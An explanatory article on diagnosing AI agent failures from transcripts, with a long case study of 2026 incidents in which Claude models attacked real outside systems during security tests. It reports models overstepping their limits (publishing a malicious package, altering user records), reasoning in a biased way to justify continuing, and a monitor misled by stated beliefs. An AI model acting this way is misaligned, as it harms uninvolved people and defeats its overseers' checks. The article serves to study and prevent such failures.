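An observer who sees only an agent's choices must make assumptions to tell a false belief from bad planning. Developers of language-model agents usually have more evidence, because these agents leave a transcript of what they observed, the reasoning they wrote, the tools they called (such as a database search) and what each tool returned. After a failure, developers read the transcript to find the step where the run went wrong.

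In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) needed 62.5 hours to label 170 failed runs. Because this work is slow, researchers increasingly give the transcript to another language model, called the judge, and ask it to identify the faulty step.

### What the labels record

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, set the usual form of the task. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a job. Experts marked one agent and one step in each run as responsible for the failure. Developers can learn where to look from a step number, but not whether the agent had a false belief or reasoned badly.

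MAST, another scheme from 2025, sorts failures into 14 types. Its developers drew the types from transcripts, and their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect agreement. Few of the types match either kind of error. One of them, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes as losing track of prior context, leaves a gap in the agent's state belief. When an agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning, it may have made an inference error or a slip. An agent that wrongly confirms a bad result may have a false belief about what a good result looks like, or may have checked carelessly.

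Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs from ITBench, in which agents investigate outages in computer systems. Failed runs of Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure each, against 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Across the three models tested, wrongly confirming a result was the strongest predictor of failure. Sebin and colleagues recommend that agents produce outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before they finish. But a type of failure that is common in failed runs may not have caused them. The article also lists wrong confirmation as fatal in one place and recoverable in another, and it doesn't report how accurate the labels were.

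*AgentDebug* sorts errors by whether they occur in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. Its dataset contains annotated failures from a simulated household, an online shop and general assistant tasks. These categories come closer to separating a wrong world model from faulty reasoning, since a memory error usually means a false or missing belief and a planning error usually means faulty inference. However, an agent that plans well from a false memory will still produce a bad plan, and an annotator may blame the planning. AgentDebug's step accuracy was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative, and its feedback raised agents' task success by 26% in relative terms. The gain in success is weaker evidence for the diagnoses, because a second attempt may succeed even if the diagnosis is wrong.

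Barke and colleagues categorized each run by the first failure the agent did not recover from, using nine categories. The table pools their four groups of runs and combines three categories of failure that lie outside the agent.

| Category | Share of 170 runs | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 31% | World model |
| Departed from instructions or plan | 24% | Inference or objective |
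| Request blocked or unsupported, or system failure | 14% | Neither |
| Lacked information about the user's request | 12% | World model, or inference if the agent should have asked |
| Invented or dropped information | 10% | World model |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 8% | Objective, or a false belief about the user |
| Made an invalid tool call | 1% | Any of these, or a slip |

No category covers bad reasoning from correct facts. A robot that knows a mug is dirty and shelves it anyway would probably count as departing from its instructions.

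Other schemes do the opposite and count false beliefs as reasoning failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* puts missing and wrong context under "reasoning", and *TRAIL* (2025) does the same with misread tool outputs. A high count of reasoning failures under either scheme could consist largely of false beliefs. Annotators find it easier to separate failures of the agent from defects in the task, such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they reached a kappa of 0.929 on this distinction for software engineering tasks.

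### How often judges find the right step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as judges on the Who&When benchmark. The best score for naming the exact step at fault was 52.4% in short runs and 39.3% in long ones. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the order of the top few models means little.

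Judges do better with help. The AgentRx system checks each step against rules drawn from tool descriptions, company policies and the run so far, then gives the judge a list of violations. For very long runs, *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RCTA, which retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether each one introduced an error or inherited it from an earlier instruction. The table gives the best scores from the three papers.

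| Failed runs | Typical length in steps | Judge or system | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | AgentRx | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks (RelWork) | 10 | AgentRx | 61.5% |
| Who&When, short | 9 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 36 | AgentRx | 42.7% |
| Who&When, long | 29 | Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | AgentRx | 36.4% |
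| LongRCA Bench | 145 | RCTA | 24.1% |

Accuracy is lower on longer runs, although the tasks, models and labelling rules also differ. The top score is less impressive given that a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time and a judge without AgentRx scored 80.2%.

People also disagree about which step was at fault. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements. RCTA's 24.1% therefore looks less poor compared with the annotators' 40.3% agreement than with a perfect score.

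*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of these disagreements come from different views of what the agent should have done. For example, one expert may expect it to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

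In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are. They scored each judge on how closely its ranking of the steps matched the number of experts who had marked each step, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs, where random ranking scored 0.31, but only 0.44 on long runs, where random ranking scored 0.13. Disagreement among experts explains part of the judges' poor performance on earlier benchmarks, but judges still have trouble with long transcripts.

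Barke and colleagues report much better agreement among human annotators, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. The annotators shared a detailed set of category definitions, which makes agreement easier. But people who read the same transcript by the same rules can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Judges may also have more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained activation probes on seven small models to pick out the faulty step. On short runs the probes were right 36.5% to 47.6% of the time, compared with 23.8% for the best prompt. They then strengthened the link between the parts of each network that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which brought accuracy to between 22.2% and 38.1%. However, the probes had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark,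 so they could have learned regularities such as which steps usually contain the mistake.

### One misreading, four decisive steps

In this invented transcript, an agent has to free up storage by deleting database copies that nobody uses.

| Step | What the agent does | Follows from the steps before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the usage log for a copy named orders-2 | Yes |
| 2 | Receives "test servers: 0 reads; live servers: 4,112 reads" and writes "orders-2 had no reads this month" | No |
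| 3 | Writes "Policy allows deleting copies with no reads this month, so orders-2 can go" | Yes |
| 4 | Removes the lock that protects orders-2, as policy allows for copies due for deletion | Yes |
| 5 | Deletes orders-2, which takes an online shop offline | Yes |

At step 2, the agent drew a false belief from a correct log. Everything afterwards follows from that belief, so the harm belongs to the model term in the cost identity. More careful planning after step 2 would have led to the same deletion.

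Researchers often define the cause of a failure as the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. To test a step, they correct it, let the agent continue from there and see whether the outcome changes. Another test is to have the agent generate the step again several times without correcting it, since a language model's output is partly random. The table shows possible results of the two tests.

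| Step | Correction | Deletion after the correction? | Deletions in ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Live servers made 4,112 reads" | No | 6 |
| 3 | "Policy forbids deleting orders-2" | No | 10 |
| 4 | Leave the lock on | No | 10 |
| 5 | Keep the copy | No | 10 |

Four steps pass the correction test, because each led to the next and changing any one of them would have prevented the deletion. The earliest is step 2. But a different query at step 1, asking only about live servers, might also have saved the copy, although step 1 contained no mistake. A step can pass because a change there would have prevented the failure, even if the agent did nothing wrong at that step. The test can also miss real errors. If the agent had misread two logs and either misreading was enough to cause the deletion, correcting just one would change nothing.

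The rewrites point more clearly to step 2, because the agent sometimes reads the log correctly on another try but always deletes the copy once it has the false belief. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this kind of test and measures how much rewriting a step shifts the range of outcomes. When steps interact, it divides the blame among them using Shapley values. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a given point in the run with the chance from the start. Here the chance of failure would rise from 60% to 100% at step 2. But an agent that misread the log the same way every time would fail in every rewrite, and neither method would single out the misreading.

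Correcting step 2 also helps identify the kind of error. If the agent keeps the copy once it has the right figure, its inference was sound. If it deletes the copy anyway, its inference or its aim is at fault. Correcting step 5 prevents the harm but doesn't reveal its cause.

### Replaying a run faithfully

Researchers apply many failure labels without running this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give the example of AgentLocate. This system defines the decisive step by what would happen if the step were corrected, but its judge estimates that outcome from the log. They argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

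Some newer methods do replay the run. *REFLECT* picks a suspect step, reruns the agent with a repair designed for that step, and uses the result to refine the diagnosis. *Who&When Pro* instead replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error. This produced 12,326 failures whose origin is known, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *AgenTracer* also creates labels by replaying runs and inserting faults.

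A replay has to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its text. Suppose engineers correct the agent's reading of the log only after step 4. The agent has the right belief, but the lock is already off, which would not have happened if it had read the log correctly. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the engineers have to restart from before step 2 or put the lock back.

A snapshot that seems complete can still replay differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, so comparing them only with one another would have shown no problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot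 had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference.

The final result was the same in every case because the program retried failed tools. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a language-model agent does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first replaying the run without edits to see how closely it matches the original.

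### Valid steps from a false premise

Judges can also check a transcript one step at a time. This approach grew out of process supervision, in which people or models rate each step of a solution as well as its final answer. In an influential 2023 study, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings of steps in mathematical solutions to train a model that checks such solutions. A mathematics problem usually states all the facts a solver needs, so a solution should be right if every step is valid. An agent, however, gets most of its facts from the world as it works.

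A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the agent's earlier statements would pass steps 3, 4 and 5 of the database transcript. It would catch step 2 only if it compared the agent's statement with the log. Labellers could instead mark as wrong every step that depends on an earlier mistake. They would then fail every step from 2 onwards, but they would still have to find the misreading first.

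In a real case from LongRCA Bench, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay. Later planning and verification kept these figures, and an agent that corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget didn't notice the wrong hotel prices. The human annotator traced the failure to step 73, where the first wrong price appeared.

An agent may also be slow to question its own statements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved a false claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An agent that rereads its own transcript may therefore be bad at spotting its false premises.

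AgentRx extends step-by-step checking to some premises by comparing an agent's statements with raw tool outputs. In one retail run, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, but AgentRx counted a different number in the product data. Giving the judge such evidence raised its step accuracy on retail runs from 29.9% to 42.7%. In a separate comparison, the judge went from recognising two thirds of misread tool outputs as such to recognising all of them.

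The evidence can also mislead the judge when it concerns a later symptom. In another run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly. AgentRx highlighted a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, and the judge identified the filter as the cause.

Comparing statements with tool outputs also fails when the output itself is wrong. Suppose the logging service had stopped counting reads from live servers and reported no reads at all. The agent would have read the log correctly, and all five steps would pass both kinds of check. Only evidence from outside the transcript, such as a direct check of which database the live servers are using, would show that the shop still needed orders-2.

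### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

People who diagnose a failure from a transcript usually assume that the agent acted on the reasoning it wrote. Researchers test this assumption by adding a hint about the answer to a question, then checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises two such studies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. In 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained activation probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. After the model had written its reasoning, the probes predicted it better than the language model did.

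*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how researchers deliver the hint. Even if a model doesn't mention the hint, its written steps may still have affected its action. The borrowed reasoning in the grid experiment showed that the text can influence an action, but the text may leave out other things that influenced it.

Sometimes the transcript shows a mismatch between reasoning and action. Sebin and colleagues found actions that contradicted the stated reasoning in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs. The model often identified the right next step and then issued an irrelevant or redundant command. An omitted reason is harder to spot, because the stated reasoning may still fit the action. The database agent might have decided to delete orders-2 because its instructions stressed the cost of storage, and only then written that nobody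 was using the copy. The transcript would look the same as if the misreading had caused the deletion, but in a replay with the figure at step 2 corrected, the agent would still delete the copy. Without that replay, a reader who trusts the stated belief may blame a misreading that made no difference. In security tests of Claude in 2026, a model's stated belief misled a monitor.

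## The Claude security-test incidents of 2026: a diagnosis revised

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude language models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic found the attacks by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

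The review turned up three incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model of similar ability lost its assigned target when that machine shut down on schedule. It looked for another and broke into an unrelated company's system.
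- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded and altered user records.

All three models were still trying to complete the exercise.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traced the attacks to a false belief. The models' exercise was to attack other machines, and the prompt had told them that they were in a closed simulation, so they took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable and judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) than to a failure of alignment. On this reading, the models had a wrong world model but reasoned soundly from it.

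Some facts in the July account already did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Only the internal model stopped after recognising a real company. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might respond better.

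A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still blamed operational security but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave the full revision on 9 September. It named the faults biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

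Anthropic also withdrew the basis of its first diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, and investigators who wanted to disclose the incidents quickly had taken this as what the models believed. A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its actions. Even when the model sincerely states a belief, it may have had no good reason to hold it.

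### How the investigators tested the models' beliefs

For the September assessment, the investigators read the transcripts again and applied four other methods.

They asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and sampling the model's answers. The answers depended on the wording, and "What's going on?" often produced a different one from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question can also prompt reasoning that the model never did during the run.

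They gave each tool output from the run separately to a fresh copy of the same model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. This tests whether the model can recognise the evidence, but the fresh copy lacks the other information the original had, including any good reasons for doubt.

Resampling with edited evidence is a substitution test, like correcting a step in the database transcript. The investigators changed one thing, such as how real a tool output looked, shortly before a harmful action. They then restarted the model from that point many times, with and without the change, and compared how often it took the action.

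If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. This test works only if the edit changed the belief, so the investigators have to check that too. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool outputs, which may have been unrealistic. The rest of the transcript also stayed the same, so a model might continue an attack partly because it had already started one.

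Finally, the investigators looked at the models' activations with two interpretability tools. A natural language autoencoder describes the activations in a paragraph of text, which can include false details. The template lens measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word, and it gives only scores for single words.

Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But resampling is better evidence for the cause of an action because it measures the model's behavior. The July diagnosis went wrong because it was based on what the models said.

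### Mythos 5 and the evidence it discounted

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the tool outputs to have come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the original model treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. The comparison is uneven because the fresh copies had to answer, while the original model only volunteered remarks. Among the outputs on which it took a position, it still called only about 1.5% real.

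The follow-up questions allow a fairer comparison, since the model had to answer those too. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the software replaced the transcript with a summary, which happens when a model's context window fills up.

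The investigators then edited the evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they made the environment look more real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun, it noted that it was looking at either the real thing or "a very complete simulation" and went ahead anyway.

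This counts against the July diagnosis, which implies that a model that doubted it was in a simulation would have held back. But the edit may have changed the model's words more than its beliefs. When the investigators asked at the end of reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model said they might in 17% of cases with the edit and 10% without it, and the margins of error overlapped. The investigators also asked this in reruns that started from an earlier point, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the previous figures.

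A stronger edit did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route. When a line in the tool output stated outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published that way, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish. The model's belief about whether it was on the real internet therefore did affect its actions, but only when the evidence ruled out a simulation.

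Instructions had a similar limit. The investigators inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of an instruction it had just been ready to obey. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

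The interpretability tools gave weak signs of unspoken doubt. In 19% of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. Of the follow-up answers in which the model defended its actions, the autoencoder described 4% as rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing a justification in those answers, so the autoencoder may only have described the text. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.

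### How much the prompt explains

The gap between 79% and 1% is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the original model had read a prompt saying there was no internet access and the fresh copies had not. A good reasoner would give that statement some weight.

Suppose each output is four times as likely if the system is on the real internet as if it is simulated. A fresh copy of the model with no other information starts at a 50% chance that the system is real and should move to 80% after one output. A model that trusts the prompt might start at 1%. By Bayes' rule, each output multiplies its odds that the system is real by four.

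| Outputs seen | Chance that the internet is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 91% |

The fresh copies would call every output real, while a perfect reasoner in the middle of the run would still call the first three simulated, so part of the gap could come from sound reasoning. But Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and on these numbers the evidence should have outweighed the prompt's assurance within the first few outputs.

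The calculation assumes that each output is separate evidence. If the test's designers had built a faithful copy of the internet, it would produce nearly the same outputs as the real one, and even a thousand of them would do little to distinguish the two. Anthropic made a related point in July when it said that security exercises often include realistic details. The answer then depends on which explanation was more likely to begin with, and a connection that someone forgot to close is far more ordinary than a convincing copy of much of the internet.

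Comparisons in which the prompt stayed the same give better evidence of bias. As Mythos 5 gathered more evidence over the run that the internet was real, it became less willing to say that its actions could do harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked to explain itself, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

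The error could also come from the model's starting assumptions. Claude models do much of their training in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline them to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That would be a false prior, which is a fault in the world model. It could explain why the mistakes are all in the same direction, but not why the answers depend on who will read them. The fresh copies, which had the same training, also showed no general tendency to call things simulated.

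Biased reasoning therefore complicates the distinction between the two errors, because it is faulty inference that produces a false state belief. If the accounting starts at the moment of an attack, the cost identity assigns the harm to the model term, since attacking followed from the belief. If it starts at the beginning of the run, with the prompt and the tool outputs as the model's information, the identity assigns the harm to the inference term, since a perfect reasoner would have drawn a different conclusion from the same record. The second accounting is more useful for repair, because the model already had plenty of evidence and adding more of the same did little.

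### An incident without the misconfiguration

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain those actions.

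In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the most serious of these runs for AISI. Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a software project, a real person with no part in the test, whom it described as simulated. The researchers restarted it from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 statements implying or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool outputs.

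The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

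This is the pattern from *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, in which a model answers the factual question correctly and then takes the wrong action. Here the model also answered correctly about what the rules allowed. Six of the seven models tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

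Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments behind the models' wrong answers. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence for either explanation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

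The mistakes always favoured continuing, as one would expect if the goal of finishing the task influenced the reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect, since they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### The internal model's lucky stop

After losing its target, the internal model ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the model itself, in its reasoning, had judged 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. When the investigators replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

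The July account credited the model for stopping once it recognised a real company. The investigators restarted the model from that moment and counted how often it stopped within ten actions. In some reruns they changed the evidence, and in others they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves.

| Change | Reruns in which it stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
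| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by asserting that the systems are real | 100% |
| Reasoning opens by asserting a simulation | 0% |

The original stop was therefore a rare outcome, though the model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But if the same reasoning kept recurring, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

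The last two rows suggest that this model acts on its beliefs. It always stopped once its reasoning included the statement that the systems were real, so the fault lay mainly in how it reached its belief. The neutral statement is the right comparison because interruption alone raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. As with the grid-world agent, though, the model may have followed the inserted sentence without believing it.

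When asked follow-up questions, the model conceded at least some bias every time. The question in Anthropic's published example described the bias before asking about it, so some of this agreement may be deference.

Correcting the model's belief did not stop it from looking for a target. When the investigators replayed the checks with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never tried to attack the real systems, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When it had a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. After it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, however, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

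### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

When asked during the attack whether its target was a real company, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, citing in its reasoning that it could reach the website from the exercise network and that the name matched.

The investigators tested both beliefs by adding evidence to the transcript. The table shows how often the model then acted against the company's systems.

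| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model had already identified the company as real. Evidence about permission cut the total by two thirds and nearly eliminated the more intrusive actions. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition, which would make a drop of that size hard to attribute to chance.

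This suggests a false belief about authorisation, but the banner and the note are also prohibitions, so a model might obey them without changing that belief. A plain statement that the company had no connection with the exercise would test the belief better, because it prohibits nothing.

The belief itself came from careless inference. In reruns of key moments, the question of who owned the site or whether the model had permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not cover them. It could infer this from the information it already had, but had not considered the question unprompted.

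### Recklessness as an objective error

Recklessness fits neither of the two main categories easily. If a model weighs harm to outsiders too lightly, that is an objective error.

Suppose a model gains one point by attacking a system that belongs to the exercise and loses H points by attacking an unrelated one. If the system has a probability p of being unrelated, attacking it is worthwhile by the model's own standards only if 1 − p is greater than p × H, so H must be less than (1 − p)/p.

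| Chance that the target is unrelated | An attack is worthwhile only if H is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that it was a real company unrelated to the exercise. Good reasoning from that estimate would support an attack only if harming such a company mattered less than three times as much as capturing a flag, and few people would accept that weighting. The same calculation helps make sense of Mythos 5's retreat from 5% to 1 or 2%, since the lower figure makes the same attack easier to justify.

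But the model may have had a better weighting and never done the calculation, which would be an inference error. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the actions alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The models' statements suggest that their aims were sound but badly applied. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal model said it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

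The scope reminders are also evidence against a settled disregard for limits. A model that did not care about scope would have ignored the reminder wherever it appeared, but Mythos 5 obeyed it 90% of the time when it came last. The model had some regard for the rule, but that regard did not last three turns.

The most plausible account combines the two kinds of error. Training that rewards finished tasks may give a model an excessive drive to finish them, and that drive may bias how it interprets evidence about whether it should stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also think task completion is the likely motive, but note that this is hard to establish. If they are right, correcting the model's false beliefs one at a time would not remove their source.

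### A monitor that accepted the premise

Developers use other language models to monitor transcripts for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on statements in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

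The monitor had checked whether each action was permissible if the stated premise was true. A reviewer who accepted Cruise's collision record would have approved the pull-over in the same way. Mythos 5's false belief gave it a justification for the attack and also kept the monitor from recognizing the attack. The model need not have intended to mislead the monitor, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

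Removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The monitor flagged the internal model's run, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger the monitor in that run. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either. The three incidents do not show how many false alarms this would cause in ordinary security work, where harmless exercises also look like attacks.

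Monitors that block actions as they happen gave mixed results. The classifier that guards Claude's autonomous coding mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The classifier's instructions allowed the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the internal model's run looked unusually like one. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents to detect escapes from test environments reliably caught all three.

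### The repairs that followed

The July diagnosis led to fixes outside the models. Anthropic stopped its security tests and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that build test environments. It also suggested that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. The later experiments support this for Opus 4.7 but raise doubts for Mythos 5, because a reminder quickly lost its effect. Still, a limit stated at the start might have kept Mythos 5 from forming the plan.

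Proper isolation would have prevented the harm whichever diagnosis was right. But isolation does not change how the model behaves, and AISI's incident shows what can happen when a model has internet access by design.

The September diagnosis shifted attention to training. Anthropic now uses more training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. It had an early set of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the version without them, which staff found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

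To check, the researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such tasks. A grader scored biased reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it does not show where the bias came from. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was simulated. The rate fell as training went on, so Anthropic could not identify the training as the root cause. It has since fixed or removed many of the environments involved.

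To test for recklessness, Anthropic added tasks to its pre-release checks, including a capture-the-flag task that can't be solved without going out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger difference using 100 scenarios of their own, in which Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

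These figures may overstate the improvement. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often, and they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. The figures may also understate the improvement, because in Anthropic's simulated runs the newer models caused severe harm only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, since a model that excuses harm this way may do the same when it is mistaken.

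Giving models a working way to give up on a task may be one of the easier fixes, judging by how readily the internal model used one. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, also supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the harness kept it running. It then attacked an outside system.

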